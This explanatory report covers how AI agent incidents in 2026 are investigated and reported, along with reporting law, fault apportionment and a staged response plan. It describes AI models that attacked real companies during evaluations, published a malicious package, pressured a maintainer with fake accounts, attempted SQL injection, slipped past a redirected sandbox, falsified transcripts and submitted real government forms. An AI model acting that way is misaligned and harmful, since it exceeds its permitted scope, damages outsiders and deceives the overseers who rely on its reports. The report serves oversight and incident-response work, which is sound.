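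Anthropic revised both its view of the models and its description of the operational failure. In July it described a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", said that better checks on either side could have helped, and promised to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, described a misconfiguration inside a third party's environment. On September 9, Anthropic said the immediate cause was in "the outermost layer of a third-party evaluation environment".

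These descriptions are compatible, but the later ones put more of the operational failure on Irregular's side. They also suggest different repairs. The companies need to write down what they have agreed if they misunderstood each other, and check the settings if someone failed to carry out an agreement. Neither Anthropic's July account nor Irregular's statement gives the terms the two companies had agreed on internet access.

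Anthropic also wrote in August that its internal security had not been a contributing factor, which is true in the sense that no model had to break out of Anthropic's systems. But in the same post, Anthropic acknowledged that its security work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. That lack of oversight helped the incidents continue unnoticed, so it was a contributing factor in the ordinary sense of the term.

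Irregular said little at first. Its spokesperson told Axios that the company's own investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency" (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Axios corrected its story to make clear that the models had used a connection that was already open and had not "escaped".

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company waited for the relevant customers to comment before publishing its findings. Irregular accepts that its engineers chose the fictional company's name and that their initial review missed the real website, which was not widely known. It says the models' instructions included the simulated target's internal addresses, and that the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs.

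Irregular also argues that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behavior, because the real website was so poorly protected that most leading models could break into it. This is a good argument about capabilities, but it has no bearing on whether a model should attack a company it recognizes as real, as Opus 4.7 did.

Irregular and Anthropic count the incidents differently. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario that affected several customers, and says that later disclosures refer to the same underlying issue. But Anthropic's three July incidents each involved a different scenario, and only one involved the shared name. Irregular's count fits the mistaken name but doesn't obviously cover the malicious package that Mythos 5 published. *The evaluations were never sealed*, a blog post by Onyx Digital Intelligence (2026), counted seven incidents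 that organizations had disclosed by August 6, and linked five of them, at three AI developers, to Irregular. A developer reading only its own transcripts could not have known that Irregular's tests were also going wrong at other developers.

Irregular's explanation of why nobody noticed is more convincing. The company runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often hundreds of turns into a run. Ordinary monitors also flag most of the models' legitimate actions, because the models are supposed to be hacking. Still, a much simpler alarm, triggered by any connection to the public internet, would have worked here. In an environment meant to be sealed, such a connection is a fault whatever the model does with it.

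Anthropic has now asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to four practices:

- Tests run in a sealed environment without internet access by default, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the runs begin, the model tries to escape under close human supervision, and the partner confirms that the task is solvable.
- Every prompt states what is in scope and phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as descriptions of the environment.
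- A monitor that has been given the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and it alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes outside that scope.

Together, these practices address every failure in the table except the model's own conduct. The partner does most of the work, although Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. The practices also take time. Anthropic wants partners to test an environment at length before they begin, which will be difficult if results are still due in two or three days. A developer that insists on such deadlines would share responsibility for the checks its partner skips.

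### Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs

These accounts include little from the organizations that Claude attacked. Anthropic did not name them, and the two it had reached by July 30 had not detected the activity. In a smaller incident that October, the affected organization, the research group Epoch AI, published its own report. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the group's site and impersonated its staff, without accessing private data. The agents were part of an alignment test by an evaluation company, Trajectory Labs.

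Trajectory published its account on the same day, November 13. According to Neely's summary of both accounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026), Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's live site for benchmark answers that did not exist and attempted an SQL injection, which tries to slip commands into a website's database. Trajectory then redirected them to a local copy, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's numerical address and went back to the site twice. Trajectory also disclosed a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

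The redirection changed where the agents looked, but they still had an impossible task and an order to keep trying. OpenAI's repair after its July 4 outage had a similar weakness.

Epoch could check its own servers for what the agents had attempted, while Trajectory could explain the task, the prompt and the gap in supervision. Because each had information the other lacked, it was harder for either to leave out an inconvenient fact. Neely argues that knowing the other would publish disciplined both organizations more than any law. He also concedes that two reports are weak evidence for a general claim and that both organizations had reputational reasons to be open.

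This kind of discipline works only if the victim notices the activity and can find out who is responsible. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of reports on agents' activity online, includes a case from October 2026 in which something that looked like an agent searched five historical newspaper archives. The volunteers who reported it could not identify the model or its operator.

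Epoch proposed that evaluators obtain informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterward. Consent would make testing fairer, and it would also help trace causes, because a website's owner would know whom to contact about strange traffic.

### Three answers on Deepwater Horizon

No AI incident has been examined from every side, but investigators have done this for the explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. On April 20, 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the rig and killed 11 workers. Oil leaked for 87 days. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its drilling crew, and Halliburton had pumped the cement that was supposed to seal the well.

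A few hours before the explosion, the crew checked the seal by reducing the pressure in the well and watching whether it rose again. The drill pipe showed 1,400 pounds per square inch when it should have shown none. The crew and BP's supervisors on the rig accepted a mistaken explanation for the reading and treated the test as a success. Three later investigations all found that this was a serious error but drew different conclusions from it.

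BP's internal investigators published first, on September 8, 2010. They set out to determine what had happened and recommend changes to BP's operations. They identified eight failures, from the cement to the rig's gas alarms, and found that Transocean's crew and BP's supervisors had both misread the test. Most of the eight involved work or equipment from Transocean or Halliburton. The investigators concentrated on the well and the rig and gave little attention to BP's senior management. Transocean called the report self-serving and blamed BP's "fatally flawed well design". In its own report nine months later, Transocean mainly blamed BP's decisions.

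The National Commission, which President Obama had set up to advise on the future of offshore drilling, reported in January 2011. It found that neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the pressure test, and that federal rules did not require the test. Contracts can leave gaps like this between companies' duties. The commission traced most of the mistakes to poor management at the three companies and also criticized the regulator. It did not divide the fault into percentages and did not need to, because its task was to recommend reforms.

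Judge Carl Barbier, by contrast, had to decide who was liable. In September 2014 he assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. He gave considerable weight to a phone call less than an hour before the blowout, in which a BP supervisor on the rig described the test to a BP engineer in Houston. The engineer pointed out that the readings did not fit a properly conducted test, but neither of them stopped the work.

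The judge found BP grossly negligent, which raised the maximum federal pollution penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 a barrel. For the 3.19 million barrels he later attributed to the spill, the maximum rose from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion. BP settled that penalty for $5.5 billion. A finding needs a precise legal standard when so much money depends on it, but the commission's recommendations did not need one.

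Barbier's percentages covered only the companies on trial, so the regulator received no share even though the commission had found it at fault. The percentages also did not fully determine who paid. BP's drilling contract required BP to cover other people's claims against Transocean for oil that escaped below the surface. Barbier had ruled in 2012 that this obligation held even if Transocean was grossly negligent, though it did not extend to punitive damages or federal penalties.

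The case also shows why investigators should not leave evidence with the company it might embarrass. Halliburton had criticized BP for using six centralizers, devices that keep a pipe in the middle of the hole, when Halliburton had recommended 21. After the blowout, Halliburton employees ran computer simulations that showed little difference between using six and using 21, and then destroyed the results. In 2013, the company pleaded guilty to destroying evidence.

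### Calculating shares of a cause

Barbier reached his percentages by judgment. A formula can also produce percentages, and they may look more objective than they are.

Suppose an agent causes harm only if its model is reckless and at least one of two network routes is open. The developer left route A open, and its evaluation partner left route B open. The model's recklessness passes the but-for test because there would have been no harm without it. Neither open route passes, because the other would still have allowed the harm, as with the retailer's stopped backup and expired key. The NESS test would count both routes as causes, but it would not assign a share to either.

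The Shapley value addresses this problem. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide what a group achieves among its members. An investigator starts with none of the three factors present and adds them one at a time. The factor that first makes the harm possible gets the credit for that order. The investigator then averages each factor's credit over every possible order.

| Order in which the factors are added | Factor that makes the harm possible |
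|---|---|
| Model, A, B | A |
| Model, B, A | B |
| A, model, B | Model |
| B, model, A | Model |
| A, B, model | Model |
| B, A, model | Model |

The model completes the harm in four of the six orders and each route completes it in one, so the model's share is 2/3 and each route's is 1/6. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) examines how courts could use the method to divide damages among several wrongdoers. The method is appealing because it gives both routes some weight and always gives the same share to two factors with the same effect.

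The calculation uses only the combinations of factors that cause harm, so these fractions do not measure blame. The partner and the developer would still have equal shares even if the partner had left route B open after three warnings and the developer had opened route A by following a standard guide. The calculation leaves out what anyone knew, what they had promised to do and how easily they could have prevented the harm.

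The fractions also depend on what other companies do. If a third company leaves another route open, the model's share rises to 3/4 and each route's falls to 1/12. The third route makes the system harder to secure, but it also makes the first two companies appear less responsible.

Treating each company as a single unit, instead of counting factors separately, changes the result again. The developer supplied the model and left route A open, so its two separate factors add up to 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. As a single unit, the developer has a 100% share, because its model and route alone are enough to cause the harm. The partner's share is therefore 1/6 under the first method and zero under the second, even though its conduct is the same.

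A cause with a large share also isn't necessarily the best one to fix first. In this example, either closing both routes or retraining the model would prevent the harm, but closing the routes might take an afternoon and retraining several months. The list of harmful combinations is more useful than the fractions because it shows each company that closing only its own route will not be enough.

### Joint timelines, shared evidence and a neutral lead

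Before companies argue about how much each is responsible, they can try to agree on what happened by combining their timestamped records into a joint timeline that shows who supplied each entry and which entries are disputed. For Anthropic and Irregular, it would include when the connection was opened, what Irregular told Anthropic about it and when Anthropic wrote the prompt. Those three entries would probably show whether the companies had misunderstood each other or someone had made a mistake in the settings.

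A timeline takes fairly little work to put together, and comparing records can reveal a link that neither company would find alone, as it did for OpenAI and Hugging Face. But a timeline doesn't show which events mattered, and a company can leave out an entry that nobody else knows about.

Evidence-sharing clauses in contracts can reduce such omissions. Irregular recommends that companies set up a transcript-sharing framework in advance. The clause could specify which records each company keeps and for how long, who may see them, and how soon after an incident the company must hand over copies. The logs, version histories and tool records that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping would be a sensible starting list. Sharing copies early matters most, since Halliburton could destroy its simulations only because nobody outside the company had them.

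Such a clause should also let a contractor warn its other customers, which ordinary confidentiality terms might forbid. But it can't help people who never signed the contract. Epoch, for example, had no agreement with Trajectory entitling it to the agents' transcripts.

Two organizations can also analyze the same incident separately. The UK's AISI (2026) reports that, during its test of Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI investigated how failures of alignment had contributed to the incident, and Anthropic did its own analysis. Separate analyses can expose each other's errors, but AISI had run the test and Anthropic had built the model, so neither was disinterested.

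A neutral lead investigator would need equal access to every company involved. Anthropic's description of its agreement with METR does not mention Irregular's engineers or network logs. METR may therefore be able to explain much more about the models than about the open connection. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues had to work within dates that OpenAI chose. Companies could avoid such limits by naming an investigator in their contracts and agreeing on the scope. They could supply experts without controlling the findings, as parties to an NTSB investigation do.

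The Deepwater Horizon investigators had neutral experts examine two pieces of disputed evidence. The commission asked Chevron, which had no part in the well, to test a cement mixture like Halliburton's, and Chevron could not produce a stable foam in any of nine tests. Federal investigators took custody of the blowout preventer, the device that should have sealed the well in an emergency, and hired the Norwegian firm DNV to inspect it. DNV found that a buckled drill pipe had kept the device from closing fully. BP's investigators could hardly have found this, because they published their report four days after salvage crews raised the device from the seabed.

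For an incident as small as Epoch's, two candid reports and a shared timeline are probably enough. Having a neutral party lead the investigation is easier to justify when one contractor tests models for several developers, because each developer sees only its own runs and the contractor has a business to protect.

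## What do reporting deadlines require investigators to say about causes?

A neutral investigation can take months, but some laws give a company only days to report an incident. These laws mostly let a company report a suspected link between its AI system and the harm, and explain it later. But whether a company has to report at all can depend on why its model acted as it did, which investigators may not learn until the end.

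### From event to explanation

In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote on an online form, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the date as July 18, citing a local television station. Anthropic detected the tip in late September. It told the police on October 7 and planned to publish an account two days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

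The police criticized Anthropic for taking roughly two months to detect and report the tip. If "late September" means the last ten days of the month, Anthropic took 65 to 74 days to notice the tip and another 7 to 16 to tell the police. A strict legal deadline for notification could have shortened only the second delay, by about two weeks at most, while better monitoring could have shortened the first by more than two months.

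The tip doesn't seem to have diverted police resources, but if detectives had acted on it, they could not have known that a language model had written it.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts another incident from the same set of Anthropic disclosures. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Either Anthropic noticed the May applications at the time and didn't prevent the ones in August, or it didn't notice them and the slow detection gave the model a chance to repeat the mistake.

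The time from notification to explanation can also be long. Anthropic disclosed its models' intrusions into real companies within a week of finding them, but took six more weeks to reach its current explanation.

### Four sets of deadlines

Legal deadlines mostly cover the middle interval, because they start when a company learns of an incident. Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and they can show that they meet it by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also apply to developers of the most capable models.

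| Rule | First report due | Does the company have to establish a causal link first? | Can the first report be incomplete? | Fuller report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days after learning of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious incidents | No; a reasonable likelihood is enough, or a suspicion if someone has died | Yes | No fixed date |
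| EU code of practice | The same periods, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement | No; a reasonable suspicion is enough | Yes; the root-cause analysis can wait | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovering the incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate test, but the definition of an incident includes causes | Yes; a short, plain statement is enough | No date; the company may amend its report |
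| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | As in California, whose definition New York adopted | Yes; a short, plain statement is enough | No fixed date |

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's law is due to follow on January 1, 2027. The duties behind the EU code began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Article 73 of the EU AI Act was originally set to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. Providers need to check which date applies to their system.

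Only the code of practice sets a deadline for a full explanation. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, so a company that takes four months to resolve an incident could take six to deliver the report. This schedule is reasonable for model forensics and resembles aviation's practice of publishing facts within 30 days and causes much later. But regulators in California and New York could receive a short statement and never learn the cause.

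To preserve evidence, Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering its system during an investigation if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the retailer's agent counted as high-risk, the developer could not retrain the model and then examine the new version without telling the authorities first.

It isn't always clear when a company has learned of an incident. At OpenAI, for example, on-call staff knew about the agents' message board before the leaders responsible for incident response did. A company could argue that the reporting period starts when a senior person understands the problem. That reading would reward companies for being slow to pass warnings up, so regulators have a good reason to count from when the first employee recognizes the incident.

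### When the duty to report depends on the cause

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
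- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

Applying the third and fourth categories requires some idea of why the model acted. Suppose a hospital had used the retailer's agent, and a patient had died because the agent deleted a record of a drug allergy. If the agent had misunderstood what a duplicate was, its developer could argue that it had never lost control of the agent. That argument would be much weaker if the agent had understood the instruction and ignored it. Anthropic needed six weeks of experiments to address a question like this, but the California deadline is 15 days.

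A sensible company would report the death and state that it didn't yet know the cause, and it could amend the report later. But the wording also allows a less careful company to adopt the innocent explanation early and conclude that it has nothing to report. Article 73 is better here because a suspected link between the system and the death is enough to require a report, whatever the model's motive.

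### Incidents below the threshold

California officials said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Nobody had died or been injured. SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" only for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

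The deception category comes closest to fitting the intrusion, because some agents had falsified their transcripts. The incident would be reportable only if someone showed that these small attempts to fool a scorer materially increased a catastrophic risk.

The Philadelphia tip and the visa applications don't seem to fit any of California's four categories either. New York's law will have the same gap. An earlier version of that law, which tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, would also have excluded these cases.

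OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. It also notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents had breached, not from a reporting system.

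A high threshold can be argued for because agencies have limited staff, and many minor reports could hide a serious one. Agents in cybersecurity tests, for example, constantly do things that would look alarming elsewhere. Incidents are also difficult to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The visa applications could be counted as a single incident, two batches or 20 separate cases, and each count would give a regulator a different impression.

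A reporting threshold based on injury or catastrophic damage works poorly for AI agents because it selects cases by their consequences. The agents that entered Hugging Face could have used the same methods to enter a hospital's systems. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A short form for near misses, with a full report only on request, would probably address most of the concern about the volume of reports.

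### The federal practices of October 2026

On October 16, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance with a much lower threshold, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the guidance the federal government's most detailed on securing test environments.

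The guidance uses "control incident" for significant, uninstructed behavior by an agent that breaches the limits its operator set on the task or undermines human oversight. Such behavior counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Hoefer argues that the visa applications look much like a control incident, and the Hugging Face intrusion clearly seems to be one.

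The NSA (2026) press release describes control incidents slightly differently from the guidance, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. A company that relied on the press release might leave out an escape attempt that affected only its own test servers, though the guidance would include it.

This definition also depends partly on a cause. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent, so the agencies don't treat actions caused by a prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. Investigators may not know for days whether hidden instructions influenced an agent. Because the guidance is voluntary, they can use the label provisionally and drop it later without legal consequences.

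The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Companies should collect, retain and analyze evidence. Hoefer reports that this includes keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agents did, analyzing root causes and writing an after-action report. Tampering is a real problem, given the falsified transcripts at OpenAI. Companies should also decide on severity criteria in advance and set up a channel through which affected outsiders can report an incident. Such a channel might have helped the newspaper archives that couldn't identify the agent searching their sites, but only if they could guess which company to contact.

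The agencies say a company should verify and strengthen containment before letting its agents run again. That means checking that the barrier holds as well as repairing the known route. After its July 4 outage, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found, but this did not keep its agents off the internet. As worded, the condition for resuming concerns containment, so a company could restart its agents with the root cause still unknown. This is sensible if the barrier works, but risky if the company has tested only the route the agents used last time.

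Parts of the system are unfinished. The agencies list severity scores for incidents among their future work. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants that May. It identified evidence collection, information sharing and a clearer division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as areas for further work.

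### The White House reporting process

The White House has asked for reports more forcefully than the agencies have, but has published fewer details. According to Hoefer, its Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, told developers in October that they must report any incident with their models immediately and act fast to repair the damage. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. Its demand is therefore political pressure, which may still work on companies that want government contracts.

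The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). At its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, the Department of War's head of research and engineering, to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports a 120-day timetable, which runs until mid-February 2027 if the count began with that meeting.

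By early December the task force did not appear to have published the process. Developers therefore know that they should report immediately, but not what counts as an incident, how certain they have to be about its cause, or whether anyone expects a second report. They can immediately report that something has happened, but if officials also expect an explanation at that point, developers will be guessing at the cause.

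It is also unclear who will read the reports. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which helped write the federal practices, is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. According to an AP story that PBS News carried in November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company might be less frank with technical specialists if it thinks political staff will also see its report.

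### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in US states and the EU. Two would widen coverage by requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Most of the 2026 incidents happened in training or tests, so covering those stages would by itself bring many of them closer to being reportable. In California, that would not be enough unless the state also changed the kinds of harm it counts.

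The law would also specify which data developers have to preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it. Hugging Face had cut off its attackers and published an account before anyone connected the attackers to OpenAI. If agents carried a reliable identifier, victims could notify the developer, which would shorten the time it takes the developer to learn of an incident. Legal deadlines don't limit that time. An agent that breaks its operator's rules might also remove its identifier, so victims would still need logs.

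GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR's work at OpenAI is the best argument for this, because METR corrected the company's account of the motive but could examine only the period and subjects that OpenAI allowed. A legal requirement could give investigators access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. The hard part is deciding which events are "sufficiently serious" early enough to preserve the evidence. Severity of harm would be a poor guide, for the same reason that it is a poor reporting threshold.

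The brief also recommends that developers plan how to fix failures, that someone check whether they do it, and that the whole industry hear the lessons. Finally, it proposes piloting safe harbor arrangements to encourage candid, early reports.

### The case for and against protecting reports

A safe harbor shields a company from certain legal consequences if it meets set conditions, in this case prompt and honest reporting. Hoefer notes that a candid report may include exactly what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Another developer could use these details to prevent a repeat, but a safe harbor is needed because a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use them to establish what the company knew and when.

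Early statements about causes carry particular legal risk. A company that reports within 72 hours doesn't yet understand what happened, and some of its first guesses will be wrong. If an opposing lawyer can later present those guesses as admissions, the company's own lawyers will remove them before the report is filed. The report will then give the date and the model's name but very little that would help anyone else look for the same fault.

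In US aviation, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other workers since the 1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA doesn't regulate pilots, so they can report a mistake without telling the agency that could suspend their license. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a pilot has a career at stake, while a large AI company may be able to pay a fine without much harm.

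Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their 2026 incidents without protection. Opponents of protection can cite this, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody can count the incidents that companies did not disclose. Both companies also had reputations for safety to defend, which smaller developers may not have.

A better objection is that a safe harbor could hurt victims. Hugging Face had to replace credentials and investigate a break-in that it did nothing to invite. If OpenAI's report were confidential and inadmissible, Hugging Face could find it harder to prove what had happened and recover its costs. A broad safe harbor could also encourage carelessness, because a company could run a poorly isolated test, report the damage promptly and avoid the penalty. If false statements carried no penalty, a company would have less reason to check its account before filing it.

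The law can answer most of these objections by keeping the report out of court while leaving the underlying evidence available. US law already treats the NTSB's accident reports this way. Under a similar rule for AI, a company's early theory about the cause would be inadmissible, but courts and victims could still obtain its transcripts, logs and change history. The company would still owe compensation for harm, and it would lose the protection if it lied, destroyed records or waited too long to report the incident after detecting it.

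California's SB 53 now provides a narrower protection by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law. This keeps reporters and competitors from using that law to get the reports, but a court can still order a company to produce its copy. The company gains some privacy and the public loses access, while the legal risk that makes the company's lawyers cautious remains.

In a memo of December 3, 2026, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI system did and of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around it. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, explains that the memo creates no new legal obligations but asks prosecutors to assess whether a company can justify storing no prompts or outputs. This makes it riskier for a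 company to have no evidence, which complements a safe harbor that protects only the report.

No one has tested whether such protection would make AI companies' reports more candid, so GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible. A pilot could measure how soon companies report after detecting an incident, how many near misses they disclose, and how often they suggest a cause in their first reports. It would work best if several governments took part, because a state's safe harbor can't bind federal prosecutors or European regulators. A company that has to send the same account to all of them will write it for the one that offers the least protection.

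## How can an investigation act before it knows the cause?

Before a company knows what caused an incident, it can honestly describe what happened, stop the harm, warn other users and begin some repairs. But these steps can conflict. A hasty repair can erase evidence, and a statement meant to reassure customers can commit the company to an untested cause. Working in stages reduces these conflicts, because the company takes each step only when it has the evidence that step needs.

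### Six stages

The order below borrows from accident boards and from intelligence analysts, who have rules for stating how sure they are.

| Stage | When it can start | What it produces | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain and preserve | Someone plausibly suspects that a system is doing harm | An isolated system, plus copies of its logs, settings and versions | The cleanup destroys evidence |
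| Publish facts without causes | The company's records confirm the basic events | A dated statement of what happened, what is switched off and when the next update will come | The choice of facts implies a cause |
| State competing explanations | At least two explanations fit the records | A likelihood for each, the confidence behind it, and the evidence that would change it | One favorite gets all the attention |
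| Test the explanations | They predict different results | Test results, including those that count against the favorite | Every explanation would pass the test |
| Issue findings | The remaining doubt would no longer change a decision | Causes, contributing factors, remedies and open questions | The investigation stops at the trigger, or at whatever is easiest to fix |
| Reopen | New evidence could change a finding or a repair | A revised account that explains what changed and why | New wording quietly replaces the old |

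Containment requires people who know the system. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes containment as identifying the failure, isolating the agent or rolling it back to a safe state, and then patching it. Cyber insurers already send lawyers and publicists to customers after a breach, but these people can't intervene in a running agent. The report recommends that insurers approve panels of AI specialists in advance.

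Preserving evidence can also mean copying material the company doesn't own. If hidden instructions on a web page diverted an agent, the page's owner may change or remove it within hours. The federal practices of October 2026 cover a company's own logs, but someone also has to save what the agent read.

*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, suggests tailoring information to what each audience needs. The public may need to know whether the company has paused access, why it is investigating, who is in charge and when the next update is due. Independent evaluators and officials may need much more detail. The retailer could have said at noon that its agent had deleted 40,000 customer records, that it had shut off the agent's access but did not yet know the cause, and that it would report again the next day.

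A useful test must distinguish between the possible explanations. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the model alone to find out whether a failure came from the underlying model or from what a customer built around it. They would also check whether the customer's standing instructions put inappropriate pressure on the model. If the bare model usually asks the retailer what counts as a duplicate but the deployed agent doesn't, the retailer's setup becomes the more likely cause. The bare model could also behave worse than the deployed agent, since OpenAI found that its models behaved far better with the instructions and software that customers use. Trout and colleagues expect few insurance claims to be large enough to justify this work.

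### How much doubt a repair can tolerate

Suppose that an agent has attacked an outside company during a test. The developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a misconfigured test environment was the cause and a 20% chance that it was a defect in the model. Repairing the environment costs 1, in millions of dollars, and repairing both costs 6. Leaving a real model defect in place costs 50. (These figures are invented.)

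| Plan | Loss if the environment was the cause (80%) | Loss if the model has a defect (20%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the environment only | 1 | 1 + 50 = 51 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 51 = 11 |
| Repair both now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Investigate, then repair what needs it | 1 | 6 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 |

If the developer has to decide today, it should repair both the environment and the model, even though the model is probably sound. If the probability of a model defect is p, repairing only the environment has an expected loss of 1 + 50p, which is less than the loss of 6 from repairing both only if p is below 10%. If leaving a defect would cause a loss of 500 instead of 50, that threshold falls to 1%. If the loss would be 20, the threshold rises to 25%, and repairing only the environment is enough.

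An investigation that settles the question lowers the expected repair cost from 6 to 2, so it is worth waiting for if the delay costs less than 4. The environment needs repairing under every plan, so the developer can repair it at once and delay only the decision about the model.

Containment reduces the expected loss from waiting. Suppose a defective model in normal use would do 5 units of harm a week. At a 20% chance of a defect, the expected harm is 1 a week, or 6 over a six-week investigation, which is too much. If the developer keeps the model away from live systems, the expected harm falls to 0.1 a week, but lost work adds 0.2 a week. The loss over six weeks is then 1.8, which brings the total expected loss to 3.8, compared with 6 for repairing both immediately. The developer could investigate for about 13 weeks before the total reached 6, compared with four weeks without containment.

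Real tests seldom settle the question completely. If re-running the model revealed a real defect 90% of the time and falsely indicated one 10% of the time when there was none, a clean result would lower the chance of a defect to about 3%, and the developer could leave the model alone. The expected loss would be 3.3, making the tests worth 2.7 instead of 4. If the tests caught only half of real defects, a clean result would still leave a 12% chance of one. The developer would then repair both whatever the tests showed, so the tests would be worth nothing for this decision.

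The inputs are the weak point of such a calculation. The FAA's estimate of future 737 MAX crashes depended on an assumption about pilots, and a developer's 20% may be little more than a hunch. Writing the numbers down at least shows which of them affect the decision. Here, repairing both is the better immediate choice whether the true chance of a defect is 15% or 40%.

### Likelihood and confidence

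A 20% estimate from one transcript is much less reliable than the same estimate from 500 re-runs. US intelligence agencies have a standard for expressing this difference. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs was one of several that used confidence language without explaining it. That estimate and the September 11 attacks led Congress to require in 2004 that agencies check how well their reports express uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) implemented the requirement in 2007. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives analysts two sets of terms for likelihood.

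| Probability | Terms |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance; remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely; improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely; probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely; highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain; nearly certain |

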